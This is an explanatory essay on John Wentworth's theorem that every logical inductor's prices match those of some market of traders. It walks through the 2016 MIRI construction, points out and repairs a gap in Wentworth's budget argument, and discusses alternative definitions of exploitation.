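# John Wentworth's "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction"

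## What is logical induction, and where does a market come into it?

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat each probability as the price of a share in a betting market, and they count the probabilities as good if no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited money against them at limited risk. They also built one system that meets this standard, which works by simulating a market of traders. John Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a short proof posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in August 2019, argues that every system meeting the standard has exactly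 the same prices as some market of traders.

### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, because nobody has the computing power to find it. If pressed, most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that this is slightly odd, because the digit is a particular number and isn't random.

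Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons why someone might not know what a computer is about to print. The person may not know the program's input, perhaps the result of a coin toss they did not see, and then no amount of thinking will help. Or they may know exactly what the program is, such as one that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but not have done the calculation. In that case they could find the answer by thinking alone. This second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from facts one already has, is called logical uncertainty.

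Ordinary probability theory cannot express uncertainty about mathematical facts. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its second half is true, so "if 1+1=2, then φ" is true. Probability theory requires that when A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, so a reasoner who follows it must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same rule makes φ no more probable than 1+1=3. In both cases, the reasoner cannot give φ the sensible probability of one in ten.

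Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Yuan shows that the problem is general. Any probability assignment that obeys the usual axioms of probability and gives probability 1 to a theory's axioms amounts to a probability distribution over the mathematical structures in which the theory holds. The theory's theorems are true in all of those structures, so every theorem gets probability 1 from the start, however hard its proof. Several people have proposed enforcing the rule about A and B only once somebody has proved the implication, but that leaves open the original question of what to believe before then.

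### From bets to prices

The best-known defence of the probability axioms comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued that someone whose probabilities break the axioms will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is far too strict a standard for mathematical statements, because a bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi can take money from anyone who hasn't. The only complete protection is to know every logical consequence of what one knows.

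Garrabrant and colleagues relax the standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing power and allowing the reasoner to lose some money. The reasoner must only avoid losing an unlimited amount to a fast bookmaker who never risks more than a fixed sum.

On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence of some formal language a price between 0 and 1, which is also the probability it assigns to the sentence. At a price of 0.75, the reasoner must buy or sell for 75 cents a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a deductive process produces a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to have good prices on a sentence well before it appears on the list.

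A trader is a rule that gives, for each day, the shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. An order is written as a sum, so 3φ − 2ψ means buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ. With φ at 40 cents and ψ at 30, the order costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents, which is recorded as negative cash. At that day's prices, the values of the cash and the shares always add up to zero. The trader profits only if the shares later prove to be worth more than it paid.

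A trader doesn't need an opinion about mathematics to trade. One example in "Logical Induction" compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the other, in amounts equal to the price difference. This rule works without any information about what φ means. An efficient trader is one whose strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Logical Induction" uses this cut-off for convenience. A stricter one would give less capable reasoners that run faster.

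Valuing a trader's holdings is awkward, because many sentences never appear on the list and neither do their negations. Garrabrant and colleagues get round this by looking at truth assignments, each of which marks every sentence true or false. An assignment remains plausible on day n if it makes everything released so far true and respects the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's plausible net worth is the value of its cash and shares in any assignment that is still plausible. The trader exploits the prices if its plausible net worth, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above. In symbols, writing T₁, T₂, … for the trades and D_n for the sentences released by day n, the set

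{ W(T₁ + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W a truth assignment plausible given D_n }

has a floor and no ceiling.

Their example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, forever. A trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process releases "1+1=2", the shares are worthless in some plausible assignments, so the trader may be down 50 cents for each day so far. After that, every share it holds is worth $1 in every remaining assignment, and each new purchase adds a riskless 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed the fixed amount it spent before the release, while its gains grow without limit.

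A trader can also exploit prices on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is provable on its own. The trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this forever.

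A trader exploits the market only if its plausible net worth has a lower bound and no upper bound. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares while a price is low and sells them when it rises, then does the same with 100, then 1,000. Each round makes a profit, but the sums at stake keep growing, so the trader's plausible net worth has no lower bound and it does not count as exploiting the market.

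A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits, a condition called the logical induction criterion. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, likewise requires that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk makes unbounded profit. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information and nobody can reliably beat the market.

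Many desirable properties of the prices follow from this requirement. The proofs usually assume that a property fails, then describe a trader who could make unlimited profit from the failure. For example, if the price of φ kept swinging forever between a low level and a high one, a trader could buy one share at the bottom of each swing and sell it at the top. It would never have more than one share at risk, and its profits would grow without limit. Every price in a logical inductor must therefore converge. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for everything refutable. A logical inductor therefore meets the standard that was too strict for a limited reasoner, but only in the limit.

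Coherence in the limit is not hard to get on its own, since a program could price everything at 0 and then move each theorem to 1 when its proof arrived. The more impressive property is that prices can get ahead of the proofs. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems whose proofs take 1 day, then 10, then 100, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however far behind the proofs fall. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had checked out. Where there is no pattern to find, the prices match the frequencies. For digits of pi that are far enough out, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1, provided the digits are unpredictable to efficient traders who can see the prices.

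These guarantees concern the long run and can take effect very slowly. "Logical Induction" also proves that, for any theory able to describe computer programs, no computable formula can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of a given theorem.

### How the 2016 algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues show separately that a logical inductor exists by building one from three smaller programs, which they call Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

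Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and shrinks the trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible truth assignment. Suppose the budget is $5, the trader is already $3 down in some plausible assignment, and today's order could lose another $4 there. Only $2 is left, so Budgeter halves the order. If the trader's original orders would have used up the whole budget in some plausible assignment on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all orders from then on. A trader that never comes close to losing b is unchanged. This matters for the proof because a trader that exploits the prices has, by definition, a limit on its losses, so with a large enough budget it can trade as before and still exploit them.

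TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. It draws them from a list that pairs every possible program with every polynomial and cuts the program off if it runs for longer than the polynomial allows. Every efficient trader appears on this list. For each trader k and each whole-number budget b, TradingFirm includes a copy of the trader limited to that budget, with its orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b). Trader k starts trading on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. There are still infinitely many budgets, but on any day all the sufficiently large ones leave the trader's orders unchanged, so TradingFirm can add up their weights in a single step.

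The weights keep the firm's losses small. A copy with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, which adds up to $2 over all traders and budgets. If some efficient trader exploits the prices, the firm holds a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while the rest of the firm can lose at most $2. The firm misses the trader's first few days, but this changes the total by only a fixed amount, so the firm exploits the prices too. Protecting the prices against the firm therefore protects them against all efficient traders. The firm is not an efficient trader, but a program can compute its orders.

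That is MarketMaker's job. On day n it has the firm's strategy, which is a known function of the day's prices, and it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. The firm trades in only finitely many sentences that day, so a choice of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment on this cube. For each sentence, add to the price the number of shares the firm would order at the current prices (a negative number if it would sell), and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

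new price = max(0, min(1, price + order)).

*Logical Induction* acknowledges that adding shares to prices is odd. It works because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a cube of possible prices into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. If the firm still wants to buy a sentence at that point, the adjustment pushes its price up, so the price can stay unchanged only if it is already $1. If the firm wants to sell, the price must be $0. The firm therefore can't profit at these prices under any truth assignment, because it buys only at $1, for sentences worth at most $1, and sells only at $0, for sentences worth at least $0.

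The exact fixed point may involve numbers that a program cannot write down, so MarketMaker searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough. At those prices, the firm can buy sentences only very near $1 and sell them only very near $0, and its gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars. Its total gain after any finite number of days is therefore less than $1, because the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … stays below 1 at every step. Since its net worth is bounded in this way, the firm does not exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does.

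Prices depend on orders and orders depend on prices, so if a trader switches abruptly between buying and selling, there may be no clearing price, meaning a price at which all buy and sell orders sum to zero. "Logical Induction" gives the example of a sentence χ, which is in effect the claim that "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys χ at any price below 50 cents, where χ is true, and sells it at 50 cents or above, where χ is false. The trader profits either way, and because it trades at every price, no price clears the market. Requiring traders to be continuous solves this problem. As the price rises, a continuous trader's purchases must shrink to zero before they can turn into sales, and at the price where they reach zero it does not trade. The requirement prevents traders from reacting sharply to tiny differences in price, but without it Brouwer's theorem would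 not apply.

The algorithm is impractical to run on anything substantial. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the work, described it as "theoretical rather than practical" and compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method for learning from observations, which no computer can carry out in full. Logical induction, unlike Solomonoff's method, is computable, but MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force, checking each candidate against every relevant combination of true and false.

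The construction proves that logical inductors exist. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, states the main theorem as the claim that for any deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion. Other sequences meet it too, but the theorem does not describe them. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, a short post, gets a second inductor for the same deductive process by running the 2016 construction with slower, more powerful traders. The two inductors disagree so much on certain sentences that the average of their prices is not a logical inductor. On those sentences the average stays near 1/4 or 3/4, and a trader who sells at the low price and buys at the high one is eventually right every time.

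Every logical inductor has convergence, coherence and the other properties, because their proofs use only the criterion. The 2016 paper also shows that one market of budgeted traders meets the criterion, but it leaves open whether everything that meets the criterion is such a market. Wentworth set out to settle that question.

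## What does Wentworth claim, and does the proof go through?

Wentworth's theorem is that for every logical inductor, there is a market that includes every efficient trader and has exactly the same prices as the inductor on every day. The theorem concerns only the prices, so the inductor's program may compute them in an entirely different way.

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* explains the aim by analogy with decision theory, where the standard rule is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella keeps the walker dry but means carrying it, and has a utility of 5 in any weather. Going without one has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine,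 for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

A representation theorem for expected utility starts from conditions that sensible choices ought to meet, for example that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It proves that if someone's choices meet the conditions, there are utilities and probabilities for which those choices maximise expected utility. Proving only the converse, that people who maximise expected utility meet the conditions, would leave open whether some quite different way of choosing also meets them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representation theorems are one of the main arguments for expected utility theory because they suggest that anyone with rational preferences is already following it.

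Garrabrant and colleagues showed that one particular market meets the logical induction criterion, which is like showing that expected-utility maximisers meet the theorist's conditions. Wentworth wanted to prove the corresponding representation theorem, that any prices meeting the criterion are the prices of some market.

### One trader and its counterparty

Wentworth starts with a weaker theorem about a single trader, T. If T does not exploit a sequence of prices, then some market that includes T has those prices.

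A market in this sense is a group of traders whose buy and sell orders cancel out at each day's prices. The 2016 algorithm is not quite a market of this kind. At the prices its MarketMaker picks, the combined trading firm may still be buying shares for nearly $1 each, and a reader commenting on *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* points out that no trader takes the other side of those purchases.

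Wentworth adds one. Let T(P) be T's order at prices P, and let M be a single trader that stands for the rest of the market. The market clears if

T(P) + M(P) = 0.

The prices and T's strategy are given, so M is the only unknown, and the solution is M(P) = −T(P). If T buys three shares of a sentence, M sells three shares of it at the same price. With M as the counterparty, the given prices clear the market every day.

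As Wentworth notes, this argument proves too much, because it never uses the assumption that T does not exploit the prices. In the earlier example, where the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, T buys a share every day, M sells a share every day, and the orders cancel. The same method would show that any prices at all could be the prices of a market, so the result would not distinguish logical inductors from anything else that sets prices.

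The repair is to give both traders limited budgets. T and M now trade through the 2016 algorithm's Budgeter, each with its own budget of b dollars. On each day Budgeter multiplies the trader's order by the smallest value, over all plausible truth assignments, of

1 / max(1, today's loss / (b + net worth so far)).

The bottom of the inner fraction is the money the trader has left in that assignment, so the multiplier is 1 unless today's loss could exceed it. Writing B(T) and B(M) for the two budgeted traders, the market now clears if

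B(T) + B(M) = 0.

M's holdings are the opposite of T's, so M loses whatever T gains. M can keep trading indefinitely only if T's gains are bounded.

Suppose T buys 10 shares of a sentence φ at $0.60 and later 5 more at $0.80. The deductive process then releases φ, and its price stays at $1 from that day on. The table shows each trader's net worth in dollars.

| | T, if φ is true | T, if φ is false | M, if φ is true | M, if φ is false |
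|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first purchase | +4 | −6 | −4 | +6 |
| After the second purchase | +5 | −10 | −5 | +10 |
| After the release of φ | +5 | no longer plausible | −5 | no longer plausible |

T could have lost $10 but ends up gaining $5. Buying more shares at $1 would add nothing. M never loses more than $5, so a budget of $6 is enough. In the worst case, M has $2 left at the second trade and can lose only $1 more, so Budgeter does not interfere. M's budget must exceed its worst loss because Budgeter stops a trader as soon as its losses equal its budget. For the same reason, T needs a budget of more than $10.

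Now give M the same $6 in the "1+1=2" market, and give T enough to keep buying until the deductive process releases the sentence. M sells a share for 50 cents every day. In the truth assignments where 1+1=2, which always remain plausible, each share costs M a dollar, so it loses 50 cents a day. On day 12 its losses reach $6, and on day 13 Budgeter cancels its order. T still offers to buy a share at 50 cents, but nobody is selling, so 50 cents is no longer a clearing price. With $600, M would last until day 1,200. T's gains have no limit, so M will eventually run out of money whatever its budget.

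### Does the argument about budgets work?

With budgets in place, the proof for one trader is short. T does not exploit the prices, so budgeted T does not exploit them either. Since budgeted T also cannot lose more than its budget, its gains must be bounded. M makes the opposite trades, so its losses are bounded. If M's budget is larger than those losses, Budgeter will never change M's orders.

Wentworth lists as a property of Budgeter that budgeted T exploits the prices if T does. The first step of the proof needs the converse, that T exploits the prices if budgeted T does.

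The property as listed also holds only for large enough budgets, a condition Garrabrant and colleagues include. Suppose the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on day 5. By the end of day 4, T has spent $2 on shares that are worthless in some plausible assignments. If its budget is only $1, Budgeter stops it after two purchases. The budgeted trader makes a profit of $1 and never trades again, although T would have made unlimited profits without a budget.

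The converse is true for every budget b and follows from the definition of Budgeter. Either T's plausible net worth always stays above −b, or on some day it falls to −b or below.

If the value of T's holdings always stays above −b, Budgeter never changes T's orders, so budgeted T is the same as T. T's losses are bounded by b, and since T does not exploit the prices, its gains must be bounded too.

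If T's plausible net worth falls to −b or lower on some day, Budgeter cancels every order after that day. Budgeted T has then traded on only finitely many days, so it holds a finite number of shares. Each share is worth between $0 and $1, so budgeted T's gains are bounded.

M's need for a budget is clear from the "1+1=2" market. T needs one too, because a trader can have unlimited possible gains without exploiting the prices if its possible losses are also unlimited. Suppose the deductive process never settles a particular sentence, the price is 50 cents every day, and T buys one share a day. After n days, T is up n/2 dollars in some plausible assignments and down n/2 dollars in others. Its plausible net worth has no lower bound, so it does not exploit the prices. But if M had to match all of T's purchases, M's possible losses would be unlimited, and no budget would cover them. If T has a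 budget of $6, it stops after 12 purchases. M can then lose at most $6, so a budget of $7 is enough for M.

The reader who noticed the missing counterparty in the 2016 algorithm also suggests a shortcut. The opposite of an efficient trader is also efficient, so a market of all efficient traders already contains a partner for each one, and their trades cancel out. This works for unbudgeted traders, but a budget can stop one trader in a pair and not the other. In the example with φ, suppose T and its opposite each have $6. T's first purchase puts its whole budget at risk, so Budgeter stops it there. Its opposite can lose at most $4, so it goes on to sell the other 5 shares, which now have no buyer. Wentworth's M avoids this problem because it copies T's orders, with the sign reversed, after Budgeter has changed them.

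### From one trader to all of them

The theorem about logical inductors requires a market that contains every efficient trader, so Wentworth has M take the opposite side of all their budgeted orders combined. The earlier argument still works with finitely many traders. For example, if one trader can gain at most $5 and another at most $12, M can lose at most $17 to them.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, though, and infinitely many bounded gains may add up to an unlimited total. Wentworth says the argument still works "as long as the total budget of all traders remains finite". This doesn't follow, because a trader's budget limits what it can lose, but M's losses depend on what the other traders gain. A trader with a budget of 10 cents can buy ten shares at a cent each and make $9.90 if the sentence turns out to be true. None of the comments on *Markets are Universal for Logical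 Induction* raises this problem, but it follows from the definitions.

Suppose trader 1 has a budget of 1/2 dollar, trader 2 has 1/4, and trader k has 2^(−k), so the budgets add up to $1. Suppose each trader in turn gains $1 and then stops. No trader exploits the prices, since none gains more than $1. But the first n traders together gain $n at M's expense, so M will exhaust any budget, even though every condition Wentworth states is met.

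The logical induction criterion does not rule this out for the prices of a logical inductor. All the traders together would amount to one big trader with limited losses and unlimited gains, but the criterion forbids only efficient traders from exploiting the prices, and a combination of all the efficient traders is not itself efficient. For example, infinitely many theorems might each be underpriced on some day, with a different trader ready to profit from each one and no single efficient trader able to find them all.

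The difficulty does not arise for the prices that the 2016 algorithm produces, because MarketMaker keeps the combined firm's total gains below $1. M could therefore take the other side of all the firm's trades with a budget of $2. But Wentworth's theorem is about every logical inductor, and other inductors' prices need not come from MarketMaker.

The firm's weights of 2^(−k−b) do not solve the problem in general, because they limit its losses but not necessarily its gains. If the gains of the budgeted copies of traders grow faster than the weights shrink, the firm's total gains can still be unlimited.

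This refutes the inference from finite budgets to bounded gains, but the theorem itself can be saved by choosing smaller weights. Put the efficient traders in a list, and let trader k start trading on day k with a budget of b_k dollars. Its late start makes no difference to its efficiency, so it still cannot exploit the prices. By the argument for a single trader, there is then some limit to its gains after budgeting. Let G_k be the most that it ever gains in any plausible truth assignment, rounded up to a whole number of dollars, and multiply all its budgeted orders by

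w_k = 2^(−k) / (1 + b_k + G_k).

Suppose trader 3 has a budget of $4 and can gain at most $11. Its weight is 1/8 divided by 16, or 1/128. After weighting, it can lose at most 4/128 of a dollar and gain at most 11/128, both less than 1/8. Similarly, trader k can never gain or lose as much as 2^(−k) dollars. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the traders' total net worth always lies between −$1 and $1.

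M takes the opposite side of this weighted total. Its net worth also stays between −$1 and $1, so with a budget of $2 it never runs out of money. Only the first n traders are active on day n, so M's order that day is a finite sum and changes continuously with the prices, as the definition of a trader requires. The orders cancel at the logical inductor's prices every day, and every efficient trader is in the market with a weight above zero. One can also include a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget, as the 2016 algorithm does, by numbering all the pairs of traders and budgets in a single list and weighting them in the same way.

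So Wentworth's theorem is true, at least as a statement that such a market exists. But the new weights depend on the whole future of the prices. Trader k's weight must be set on day k, but G_k is the most the trader will gain on any day, however distant. Even someone with the program that computes the prices may be unable to work out G_k, since running the program for a million days doesn't show what the trader will gain afterwards. The 2016 weights avoid this problem because they are fixed in advance.

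Garrabrant and colleagues define a trader as any sequence of trading strategies, one for each day, whether or not a program can produce the sequence. M therefore counts as a trader even if nobody can compute its orders. But the argument does not show how to turn a program for a logical inductor into a program for the matching market.

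## How much does the result tell us about logical inductors?

In a comment on *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a reader points out that the 2016 algorithm has no trader to take the other side of its trading firm's trades. The reader accepts that adding one would turn any logical inductor into an actual prediction market.

The objection is correct. Wentworth writes that the market maker finds prices at which the budgeted orders of T and M sum to zero, but the 2016 algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues only limits what the firm can gain each day. Suppose the firm orders 2 − p shares of a sentence φ when the price is p dollars. It still orders one share at $1, the highest allowed price, so no allowed price brings the order to zero. On day 10, MarketMaker can set the price at $0.9991. The firm then buys just over one share without anyone selling it. It gains about $0.0009 if φ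 is true, which is within the day's limit of 2^(−10), or about $0.00098, and loses about $1 if φ is false.

Abram Demski, who published an earlier algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences, makes the same simplification as Wentworth. In a discussion with Bunthut, he describes the market maker as setting the price "exactly where buys and sells balance" (*All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies*).

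The two descriptions agree once we count the market maker as a trader. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a person behind the market who must buy and sell at the listed prices. If that person is M, the orders always sum to zero, and the 2016 proof's bound on the firm's profits guarantees that M stays solvent.

The commenter's shortcut is to pair each efficient trader with its opposite instead of adding M. It has a second problem besides budgets, which is that the 2016 algorithm gives the two traders in a pair unequal weights. If a trader is third on the firm's list and its opposite is seventh, their copies with equal budgets have weights in the ratio 2^(7−3), or 16 to 1. For every 16 shares the trader buys, its opposite sells one, and the other 15 have no seller.

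If we gave both traders in each pair the same weight and removed all budgets, their orders would cancel at any prices, so the existence of such a market would show nothing about logical inductors.

### Does the market determine the prices?

In Wentworth's market, supply and demand don't have to determine the price, as they do in an ordinary market. If M's order is the opposite of T's at every price, every price clears the market. For example, if T would buy three shares at 60 cents and one at 80 cents, M would sell the same number at each price, so the orders balance at both.

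A small change to M can fix this. Let p* be the logical inductor's price for a sentence on a given day, p any other price the market might try, and c a positive number. Let M's order for the sentence be

M(p) = −T(p) + c × (p* − p).

T's order cancels the first term, so the orders of T and M add up to c × (p* − p), which is zero only when p = p*. If p* is 70 cents and c is 10, then at 60 cents M orders one extra share that nobody is selling, and at 80 cents it offers one extra share that nobody is buying. At 70 cents the extra order is zero, so M's actual trades, gains and losses are the same as before.

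This works only while M's budget does not affect its orders. At some price other than p*, T might place an order so large that M could not cover the possible loss. Budgeter would then shrink M's order, and the two sides might balance at that price too. A trader can also trade only finitely many sentences on a given day, while a logical inductor may price infinitely many. M can determine the price of every sentence it trades, but the clearing condition does not constrain the prices of sentences that nobody trades.

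The larger problem is that M's strategy can't be written down without already knowing the logical inductor's prices, so the market's ability to reproduce them doesn't explain where they came from.

The 2016 algorithm doesn't single out one set of prices either. MarketMaker accepts the first good enough set it finds, so the result can depend on the search order. But the search computes the prices from the traders' strategies, so nobody has to supply them in advance. Wentworth acknowledges that his theorem leaves "a huge degree of freedom" in the choice of M.

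### A test of solvency

The theorem still gives an exact condition for being a logical inductor. The condition uses a weighted mix of traders that contains one copy of every efficient trader for each whole-number budget. Every copy has a positive weight, and the sum of the budgets multiplied by their weights is finite. Prices form a logical inductor exactly when the counterparty to some such mix has bounded losses.

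For any logical inductor, the repaired version of Wentworth's proof gives weights that keep M's losses bounded. Wentworth does not prove the converse, that prices must form a logical inductor if such weights exist, but it follows from an argument that Garrabrant and colleagues use for their trading firm.

Suppose that M's losses to the mix are bounded, but some efficient trader exploits the prices. One of the trader's copies has a budget large enough that Budgeter never changes the copy's orders, so its gains are unbounded. The mix receives a fixed fraction of those gains, and the rest of the mix can lose only a bounded amount. The mix's gains, and therefore M's losses, are unbounded, which contradicts the assumption.

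The kth trader on the list starts on day k, and all its copies must start that day too, so that a larger budget can cover whatever the trader missed before then. If copies with larger budgets started later, each might miss early gains that the trader needed to offset later losses, and Budgeter might stop them all.

Wentworth's condition that the traders' total budget be finite matters here because it limits what the rest of the mix can lose, though it cannot limit what the traders win from M. Without a limit on those losses, they might cancel out the exploiting trader's gains.

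Wentworth says that the theorem "neatly characterizes" the class of logical inductors. One reason to agree is that the condition is a usable test. We can show that some prices form a logical inductor by finding one mix and one solvent counterparty, without examining the efficient traders one by one. The 2016 proof in effect does this, with the trading firm as the mix and the market maker as the counterparty.

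The condition also helps show how much freedom a logical inductor has. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A program could price "1+1=2" at zero for its first million days and still be one. On those days M would sell shares worth $1 for nothing, but its total loss would be finite, and a larger budget would cover it.

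On the other hand, the theorem follows easily from the definition. The logical induction criterion already concerns traders, prices and limited losses. If no trader can win an unlimited amount at limited risk, then someone can afford to bet against each of them. The only remaining step is to show that someone can afford to bet against all of them together, which the repaired proof does by making each trader's orders small enough.

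Representation theorems for expected utility prove more than Wentworth's theorem does. They start from conditions on someone's preferences that don't mention utilities or probabilities, and derive both. Wentworth's theorem starts with the traders and adds only a counterparty defined as the opposite of the others. The result is a correct and convenient restatement of the logical induction criterion, but it gives little independent reason to think that good reasoning about mathematics must involve a market.

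*Market Logic I* makes the related point that prices in a logical inductor come to obey the probability axioms only because the set-up assumes classical logic, by letting traders bet on every combination of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft of the theory used special trading rules for the same purpose. Under one of them, a trader holding a fifth of a share in a sentence and a fifth in its negation could exchange both for 20 cents. If a share in the sentence costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 45, the two holdings cost 10 + 9 = 19 cents, so the trader makes a riskless cent. Such trades push the two prices towards a total of $1. The rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 therefore comes partly from what the designers allow traders to do.

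### Prices and the programs that compute them

Wentworth cautions that the theorem shows only that some market has the same prices as a given logical inductor, not that simulating a prediction market is the only way to build one. This limits what we can conclude about real systems.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a person filling in a large spreadsheet of probabilities, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The person notices that a sentence of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" is true whenever it contains an even number of ones, and programs a computer to fill in as many of those cells as it can. After hearing of a new result about gaps between primes, the person revises the probability of the twin prime conjecture. If the finished spreadsheet meets the logical induction criterion, Wentworth's theorem provides a market with the same numbers in every cell, even though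 the person filled in the spreadsheet without any trading.

We also couldn't tell from the market which methods the person relied on. In the 2016 algorithm, a trader that keeps losing money eventually runs out, while a successful one can go on trading, so the traders' fortunes record which strategies have worked. In Wentworth's market, the weights are largely arbitrary. If we halved any trader's weight and M halved its opposing order, every price would stay the same. Markets that divide wealth differently among the traders can therefore have the same prices.

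So the criterion forces a market only in the sense that the program's prices must match those of some market. The program does not have to contain competing parts or keep track of which of them have done well.

### Which systems should the criterion allow?

The theorem also depends on how strictly one defines exploitation. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that prices that never change always fail the logical induction criterion, even if they are the coherent prices that a logical inductor reaches in the limit.

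To see why, take ten sentences for which the deductive process never rules out any combination of truth values. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and each can be described by a sentence. Exactly one of these descriptions is true in any plausible assignment, so under coherent prices they cost $1 in total, and at least one costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. A trader can buy at least 1,024 shares of that description for $1, and is up at least $1,023 in the assignments where it is true. The next day it sells the shares at the same price, gets the dollar back, and does the same with eleven sentences, then twelve. It never risks more than $1, but its plausible net worth has no upper bound, so it exploits the prices.

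M would be on the other side of these trades. It sells 1,024 shares for a dollar and buys them back for a dollar the next day. M never loses any cash or pays out on any of the shares, but overnight it has a plausible loss of $1,023. The next plausible loss is about twice as large, and so on, so no finite budget is enough to cover them all.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways of relaxing the definition. One is to ignore truth assignments that have no finite description, since the trader's unlimited gains occur only in an assignment of that kind. The other is to require that the trader's net worth grow towards infinity. In the example, it is −$1 most of the time, with occasional high peaks.

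Demski tells Bunthut that he prefers to value each trader's shares at current market prices. In his version, every trader sells its shares each morning and buys them again if it still wants them, and a trader exploits the market if its wealth has no upper bound. The trader in the example would gain nothing, because it always sells at the price it paid. Demski reports an unpublished proof that his definition and the original one agree for the 2016 algorithm and for a larger class of "reasonable" logical inductors.

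Wentworth expects his technique to work for other definitions of exploitation. The budget rule would need more thought for at least Demski's version, because M would have to place today's order without knowing tomorrow's prices. A rule that protected M against the worst possible price might cancel trades that would not have lost money.

A commenter on a later introduction to logical induction argues that the more important choice is between meeting the criterion for one deductive process and meeting it for every one. The criterion itself applies to prices for one particular process, but the commenter thinks the interesting systems meet it for all of them, setting their prices according to whatever sentences the process releases. The 2016 algorithm does this, since Garrabrant and colleagues show how to run it on any deductive process.

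If a system only has to work for one process, its designer can build in the answers. For example, under a relaxed criterion that allows constant prices, a system could start with the right price for every theorem of Peano arithmetic and never learn anything. But it would fail on other processes. If one process eventually releases φ and another eventually releases "not φ", a good system must move the price of φ towards $1 in the first case and towards $0 in the second, which a constant price can't do.

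The commenter also recalls an unpublished result, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, that one relaxed form of the criterion is equivalent to the original for systems that must work on every process, but is unsure whether the result needed further technical assumptions. If it holds, the choice between these two forms makes no difference to the systems that matter most.

Requiring a system to work on every deductive process affects what Wentworth's theorem shows, because the theorem provides a separate market for each process. Suppose two processes release the same sentences for 100 days and different ones after that. A system that reads only the sentences released so far sets the same prices in both cases for those 100 days. But the weights in the repaired proof depend on each trader's future gains, which may differ between the two cases, so M may place different orders during those 100 days.

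A market that represented the whole system would need a single rule for M's orders, based only on the prices and the sentences released so far. The 2016 algorithm has such a rule. The algorithm's weights are fixed in advance, M takes the opposite side of the trading firm's order each day, and M's losses stay below $1 whatever the deductive process releases. Wentworth's argument does not provide such a rule for any other system.

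## Should agents be modelled as markets instead of utility maximisers?

Theorists often model a person, firm or machine as maximising a single utility function, arguing that anything else would waste resources. At the end of *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, Wentworth says he thinks many of these arguments lead to a market instead once their assumptions are relaxed a little. He therefore proposes replacing the single utility function in many models with a market of subagents, each with its own utility function. He had made the case for this in an earlier post, *Why Subagents?* (2019).

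### Preferences by committee

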